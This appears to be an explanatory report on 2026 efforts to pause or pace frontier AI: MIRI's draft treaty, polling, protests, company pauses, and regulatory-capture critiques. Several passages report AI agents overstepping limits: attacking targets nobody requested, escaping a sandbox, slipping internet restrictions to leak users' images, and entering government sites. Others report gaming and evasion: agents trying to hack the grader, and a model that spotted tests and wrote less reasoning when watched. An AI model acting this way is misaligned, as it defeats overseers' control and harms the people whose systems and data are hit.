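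If none of this worked, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, they would have to try peaceful measures first. They would also have to announce their targets and the conditions for stopping, and they could not use the treaty as an excuse to annex territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

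Any member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still risk attack if it worked on superintelligence.

These threats are much more believable against some countries than others. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China have them and are also the countries most likely to build superintelligence. If either refused to comply, the other might decide that bombing its data centres was more dangerous than letting it continue. North Korea, which the draft's commentary discusses, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The agreement can survive defiance by a small state, but it depends on both superpowers wanting it to work.

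### Whether a rival would race ahead

The most common objection in Washington is that if America stops, China will win. Scher and colleagues accept this as an argument against stopping alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American frontier about six months into an American pause. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to agree first and then use their influence to bring in nearly everyone else. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also lists competition between companies and countries among the main reasons there is no pause yet.

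Proponents of a ban argue that China would agree to one because superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. Leaders who believed this would have no reason to race and would want to stop others from racing. The argument is weakest in assuming that leaders will believe it. A government that thinks it could control superintelligence will see it as the greatest military prize in history, and will expect its rival to think the same. According to Scher and colleagues, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. A treaty would also require a greater sacrifice from the United States, which would give up its lead.

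Deciding whether to support the treaty is harder for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent than for someone certain of it. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance should be enough to justify the treaty, because societies take strict precautions against much smaller dangers. But leaders would have to weigh that chance against the risk that the other side would cheat and build a superintelligence that obeyed its makers. Better inspection reduces the risk of cheating, so the case for the treaty depends heavily on whether inspectors could find secret data centres.

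The article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, in the AI politics publication Transformer, calls a treaty "relatively unattainable" at present. It attributes this to America's loss of influence abroad and the money that AI companies can spend on politics. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist and suggest working towards a treaty in stages. The two governments could begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to launch the first AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other about large training runs, and agree on limits only after testing ways to verify them. The early stages would be useful even if the two sides never agreed on limits, because each would learn what the other was building.

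### Who would hold the power

Belrose warned in 2023 that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might become a permanent tyranny. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China great power over everyone else, though it would not create a world government. The two countries would choose the head of the technical staff, approve surprise inspections and decide on amendments. Other members could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the limits immediately for up to thirty days.

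Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and gather chips in a few places, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they write, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They also suggest safeguards, such as limiting the authorities' powers to what the treaty requires.

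That reply is stronger if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who expects it within a few years may think shared control by two governments is safer than sole control by one company. Someone who thinks it is many decades away would compare the treaty with ordinary competition between AI companies, and would conclude that it adds surveillance with very little benefit.

The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to continue for decades. They believe a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve alignment. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree that their methods work, and once there are strong controls on misuse. Because amendments need consensus, either superpower could keep the ban in force after everyone else thought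 it unnecessary. The consensus rule protects the treaty from an impatient government, but also lets a government use the treaty to hold back a rival.

### What the public supports

The *Statement*'s website lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. Both figures show that many people feel strongly, but neither measures public opinion because the signatories are self-selected.

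Polls are better evidence, though their results depend on wording. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to Hardin, 64 percent opposed building superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". Another summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), reports that three-quarters wanted strong regulation, similar to that for medicines.

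The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have reached this figure by subtracting the 5 percent who supported unregulated development. The remainder would include people who want modest rules and do not object to superintelligence.

An earlier poll asked about something closer to a permanent ban on superintelligence. YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and 63 percent wanted regulation to "actively prevent it from ever being achieved", according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

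Support for a ban looks weaker when people can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the likely voters it surveyed preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. Most of the policy questions made people choose between options, each presented with the strongest objection to it. The survey covered 1,007 volunteers from online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, weighted their answers to match the electorate, and had a margin of error of 4.2 points.

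These results are consistent. Someone who wants scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe before it is built may see this as a required safeguard, much as Russell does. Campaigners can fairly claim that most Americans want proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, but not that most would choose MIRI's treaty, since none of these polls included questions about banning research, seizing chips or bombing foreign data centres.

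People do not necessarily vote on the issue. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. This is one reason some organisers want to campaign on those subjects first and raise extinction later. Others, including Leicht, fear that a movement with a broad agenda would drop extinction as soon as it had to compromise.

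### The size of the protest movement

Street protests have been small compared with the support found in these polls. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race demonstration outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, although the speakers included Nate Soares and Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI's American branch. It attributed the low turnout at such protests partly to their cautious demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else paused too.

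The organiser of PauseAI UK reports that attendance at its protests has roughly doubled every seven months. Its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people a year earlier, so growth at that rate would bring the figure to about 160 at most. The organiser sees the trend as a sign that a mass movement is possible, but a very small crowd can double when only a few more people attend.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

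Campaigners are also short of money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and its funding from PauseAI, the international organisation, lasted only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI warned donors that it had enough money to continue until October 2026. By contrast, Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer.

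## The AI companies' call to slow down in 2026

Protests against AI were still small in 2026, but by September the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Their companies had kept training models in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Amodei thought a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying those dangers in weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

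In June 2026 Amodei was still asking for less than a slowdown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a full day to say hello. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wanted governments to have the authority to intervene when a company deployed a dangerous system. That authority would affect what companies release but would not limit how fast they train their next models.

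Two developments that summer changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI was advancing much faster, which he attributes mainly to recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their work. Amodei admits that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could turn the whole internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are his own forecast. He also says that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

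### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement addressed to the US government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories at the launch, including chief executives and chief scientists. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories he names are Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence. Some of the signatories decide how fast their companies go, though people often call the statement the employees' letter.

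Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the signatories' argument that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

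Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had regulators in mind. The government had just shown that it could hold back models on its own. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. The vague wording also made the letter easy to sign, since people who wanted an indefinite ban and people who opposed any halt could both agree that the tools should exist.

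The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, days earlier. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Amodei published his essay the next day.

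### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* first proposes that each frontier company admit a team of outside evaluators and give them the kind of access its own employees have, which a company can do by itself. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators on these terms.

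Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, since laws take time to pass.

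Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Meanwhile, Amodei would keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised "distillation", training a model on a rival model's answers. MIRI's draft treaty would start with the United States and China, whereas Amodei wants the democracies to start and bring China in if they can.

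Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Companies would use the time to study why models misbehave, test them for longer, improve their own procedures, and learn to interpret what happens inside models. He thinks current models are capable enough to make such research worthwhile. The anonymous researcher in the effective altruists' debate had expected this of later models.

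Amodei wants to gain one or two years without halting training or giving up the American lead, which is hard to do. In a later essay, he estimated that American companies lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions. American companies would lose their entire lead if they slowed down by a year and China did not slow at all. The plan therefore depends on China's agreement or on export controls that slow Chinese companies by about as much. Zvi is less worried, because he thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says and doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if they caught up.

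### What other leaders said

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan in his reply, and that only Altman promised to do anything. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse a chatbot, but it would do nothing about Amodei's main concern, since a company can use an unreleased model, which outsiders would know less about, to build the next one.

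The two governments whose agreement Amodei needed most both rejected the idea. President Trump refused because a slowdown might help China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The export controls in Amodei's plan made it easy to see the proposal that way.

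### What the companies stopped

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work before Amodei wrote. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a model. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of new models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks for the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

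A second pause followed in September. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an agent in a training exercise had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause was a real competitive setback.

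Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

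| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning for its latest models; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | The release of GPT-6 Astra, which went ahead on 3 September |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear; Webtekno could not tell in December whether it had ended | Work on less capable models |
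| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects |
| **Anthropic, November** | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Sale of its existing models |
| **Anthropic, November** | Use of a new frontier model in research on future models | 14 days for each model | Safety research, and research with older models |

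OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September, but Siddiqui attributes that to a shortage of computing power.

The August pause shows the limits of a company stopping on its own. It gave OpenAI time to test Astra but did not oblige the company to wait for a clear result. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

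Anthropic's six-week delay is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants, but he called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time to move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei acknowledges that the smaller research projects will recover some of the lost time.

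Competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, although Hassabis had supported the call to slow down. Releases are an imperfect measure of the pace of development, because a company may have trained the models months earlier. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic also kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei's September essay.

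### Why no company wants to go first

Each company may sincerely want the industry to slow down and still refuse to do so before its rivals. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory example in which two people each act in their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose that companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race, and score their choices with invented numbers. A company gains 3 points in customers, investors and researchers if it races, and nothing if it slows down. Each company that races also adds to the danger of a catastrophe, which lowers both companies' scores by 2 points because neither could escape the consequences.

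| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: 1 |
| **A races** | A: 1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B slows down, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. If B races, A loses 1 by racing and 2 by slowing down. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and lose 1 each, though neither would lose anything if both slowed down.

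The result depends on how the gain from racing, *g*, compares with the harm to each company from the added danger, *d*. Each company benefits from racing when *g* is greater than *d*, but if both race, both end up worse off when *g* is less than 2*d*. The dilemma therefore exists only when *g* is between *d* and 2*d*. Someone who thinks the danger is very small will see an ordinary commercial race, with no reason for anyone to slow down. A company that thought *d* was greater than *g* would stop without waiting for an agreement.

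Automated research could make the temptation stronger. Today, Rodriguez says, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies working day and night, the rival might do several months' work in that time and also improve the AI doing the research. Nobody knows whether this would happen, but a company that expects it has a reason to pause now, while it would lose less ground, and a stronger reason to refuse later.

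The companies' own safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as models become more dangerous, and it used to include a promise to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In November it voluntarily delayed a model. The delay shows that a company may hold back even when its rules do not require it to, but its rivals cannot count on this. Amodei describes the November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

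Rivals have sometimes restrained themselves, as biologists did at Asilomar in 1975. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that this is easier for scientific competitors than for commercial ones, citing the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. An opinion piece in Financial Express instead makes a comparison with the Cold War, when neither superpower could assume that the other would show restraint, but both eventually accepted limits on their weapons.

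Arms control suggests two ways out of the dilemma. The first is for each company to monitor the other. Companies make this choice with every new model, so A can slow down for as long as B does and start racing again if B cheats. That works only if A can find out what B is doing, which is why the embedded evaluators are so important to Amodei's plan. Anthropic has let six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work inside the company since mid-October. Zvi complains that the evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

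The other way is to penalize racing. In the table above, any fine greater than 1 would make slowing down the better choice for both companies. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a pause to begin when a model fails a safety test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, accept a shared auditor's verdict, or obey a law. So far the companies have managed the voluntary version, but only the law would carry a reliable penalty.

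### The White House accord

Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

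Amodei says the accord recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If the auditors see enough and report what they see, each company will have better evidence about its rivals, which would make a later agreement easier. The accord also covers Meta and Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of the industry.

The accord does not change the companies' incentives, however. Internal controls, auditors and board committees do not limit how fast a company trains its models, and no court can enforce it against a company that ignores its terms. The accord also had not given the companies much confidence in one another by the end of November, when OpenAI said it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

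### The proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, published eleven days after Anthropic's record stock market flotation, Amodei asks Congress to make pacing compulsory for frontier companies. Under his outline, they would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and again before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or sale. The law would require embedded evaluators. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

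The most original part is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants Congress to require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. The wait, which a qualified agency could extend, would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

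How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly AI can build its successor. Suppose that each new model starts work on the next as soon as the rules allow, and that no work happens during the wait:

| Time to build each model | Models per year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait makes almost no difference at the slower speed, but a 90-day wait at the faster speed would remove three-quarters of the new models. The rule therefore slows a runaway process much more than ordinary development, which is what Amodei means by comparing it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because employees and older models could keep working during the wait.

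Amodei also wants regulators to set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but gives no figures. Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, discusses a more direct rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, under which independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates. Its example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²), so the choice of limit would matter as much as having one. The assessors would also have to measure a risk that experts now guess at.

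OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, because people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safeguards improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports Altman's admission on X that this was an unnatural position for him: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

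Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct piece a probability of one in four each time has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would account for better training algorithms. But Pachocki concedes that companies' scores would be hard to compare, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

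Altman and Brockman did not mention government or say who would enforce the limits, so a careful company would still lose ground to a careless one, which is the problem they complain about. Amodei's proposal does include an enforcer, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI and not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

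Supporters of a ban thought both men had asked for too little. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," wrote Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who has proposed a bill with Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). According to Punto Informatico, a law on AI development may have a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could still veto it.

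## Whether slowing AI protects the leading companies

Amodei and Altman wanted limits on an industry their own companies led, so many people asked what they stood to gain. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) pointed to the coming midterm elections and both companies' plans to go public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

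Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they should restrain. A company can achieve this by winning over the officials who enforce a rule, or by helping to write a rule that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known version of the charge comes from Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Andreessen considered the fear of AI a "moral panic", but he did not think everyone who spread it was sincere. He borrowed an economists' account of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists campaigned for the ban because they believed drink ruined lives. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the ban closed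 their lawful competitors.

In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept competitors out. Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'* quotes his prediction of a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites American banking reform after the 2008 crisis. Campaigners hoped it would rein in the biggest banks, but those banks grew bigger afterward. According to Fortune (2023), he proposed letting companies build AI as fast and aggressively as they liked while preventing them from capturing the regulators.

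The charge is strong because it requires no conspiracy. The rule may end up serving the companies even if the campaigners and the companies dislike each other and the campaigners are right about the danger.

The Dossier published a more political version of this argument, *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It.*, in September 2026. It describes two camps. The believers around effective altruism in San Francisco would like to halt AI, but would settle for a few approved developers under heavy supervision if they fail. The corporate camp, which includes Anthropic, presents the danger as real but manageable by Anthropic and its chosen partners, a message that also helps to sell shares. The writer grants that most doomers are sincere, but argues that both camps would install "permanent gatekeepers", who could write rules that made competition impossible until the leading companies'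 models had fused with the government.

This description is wrong about many of the believers, since MIRI's draft treaty would stop frontier training at Anthropic as completely as anywhere else. It better fits those around Open Philanthropy who want a careful company at the frontier.

A slowdown could profit the leading companies most directly by giving each model longer to earn money before a better one replaces it, which neither version mentions. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month until it is replaced. If that happens after six months, the company only recovers its costs. If all the leading companies agree to take nine months instead, it makes a profit of $1.5 billion. The numbers are invented, but such an agreement would tempt companies that have lost a lot of money. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Anthropic's losses from 2021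 through 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion.

The extra three months are worth much less if cheaper rivals do not slow down. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed American ones by just over four months. Developers of open-weight models could close that gap during a long slowdown that did not apply to them. A company that slows down therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want a rule that covers everyone.

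### Audits and other fixed costs

Many safety rules cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted an industry in which everyone needs "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", according to Fortune (2023). Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, has made the same complaint on behalf of small companies, Africanews reports.

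Suppose an annual safety audit costs $5 million. The second column below shows that cost as a share of revenue for three companies. The third adds an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in Illinois's 2026 law.

| Annual revenue | $5 million audit, no exemption | $5 million audit, with exemption | $200 million a year for evaluators, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
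| **$50 billion** | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| **$500 million** | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| **$50 million** | 10% | Nothing | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the audit would take a tenth of the start-up's revenue and a negligible share of the giant's. With it, the start-up pays nothing. In general, if an audit costs *F* and the law covers only companies with revenue of at least *T*, no company pays more than *F*/*T* of its revenue, which here is 1 percent. Such an exemption addresses most of the complaint about small firms, provided that audits stay cheap.

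The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. The last column shows what share of revenue that would take if a regulator came to expect it of every company above the threshold. A company with $500 million in revenue surely needs much less evaluation than Anthropic does, so 40 percent is an extreme case. But the leader's voluntary spending can easily become the standard for others and so set the cost of entering the market.

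Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a newcomer can afford, because start-ups that train large models rely mainly on investors' money. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports Scott Alexander's estimate that safety rules add at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, or $1 million to $2 million on a $100 million training run. That added cost would probably not stop a company that can raise $100 million.

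The exemption also leaves a safety gap. Because it depends on the company rather than the model, a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything could train a dangerous system without any obligations to the regulator. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety reporting, addresses this by using two tests. It covers anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but imposes its heavier duties only on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

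### Licences

A licensing requirement can exclude even a newcomer that could easily pay for an audit, because an authority must first grant approval. David Sacks calls the plan for federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as predicting years of delay, victory for China and "pure regulatory capture". Waiting for approval would delay the leaders' models too, but a leader can keep selling its old models in the meantime, whereas a start-up whose only model is unreleased may run out of money.

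The writer in Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new major national airline in 40 years. It is a good warning, but the board assessed whether the public needed another airline, not whether the airline was safe, and existing airlines could argue that there was no need. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether airlines and aircraft are safe. After Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it closed the board and kept the FAA, and new airlines soon entered the market.

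Amodei took the FAA as a model in June 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). The agency's record on competition among aircraft makers is less reassuring, since Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. Certifying a new aircraft is slow and expensive, but so is designing one, and it is hard to say how much each has contributed to the duopoly.

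Critics also ask who would do the testing. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* argues that nearly everyone qualified to evaluate a frontier model works for the companies or for institutions the companies support. Sacks says that METR, whose researchers work inside Anthropic, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative notes that it has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. These ties don't show that METR has been lenient, but they are a reason to have a public agency, rather than the companies, choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry.

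An approval process based on model size would mostly favour start-ups over Anthropic, though Townhall claims the reverse. Most start-ups would need no approval, because they train small models or build products on someone else's. The process would burden the few that wanted to train a very large model for the first time.

### Open-weight models

A rule can shut out open-weight developers without naming them. If a law requires developers to be able to switch off a model or monitor it for misuse, OpenAI can comply because its models run on computers it controls, but Meta cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. Townhall therefore names Meta as the competitor that could lose the most.

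There is a good safety argument for treating open-weight models more strictly, since nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Stricter treatment would also clearly help companies that sell closed models, because free models limit what they can charge. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", but that the companies "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting advantages over competitors. A company would ask for the same restriction whether it was worried about safety or protecting its profits, so the request is weak evidence of its motive.

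Regulators could limit the damage to competition by restricting only open-weight models above a stated level of dangerous capability, leaving those below it free to download. If the Mozilla estimate is right, open-weight developers would reach that level about four months after the companies that keep their weights private.

### A freeze

Whether a freeze preserves today's ranking depends on whether it stops all companies from advancing or only caps how capable their models can be. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a challenger's scores 80, and each gains 20 points a year. If both stop for a year, the leader is still 20 points ahead. If the rule instead caps scores at 100, the challenger catches up after a year.

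The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to wait while competitors approached that level. Some people suspected Elon Musk of signing the letter calling for the pause for that reason, because he had incorporated xAI earlier the same month. The pacing that Amodei proposes would delay everyone more equally, which would do more to keep the leaders in front. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

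### California's SB 1047

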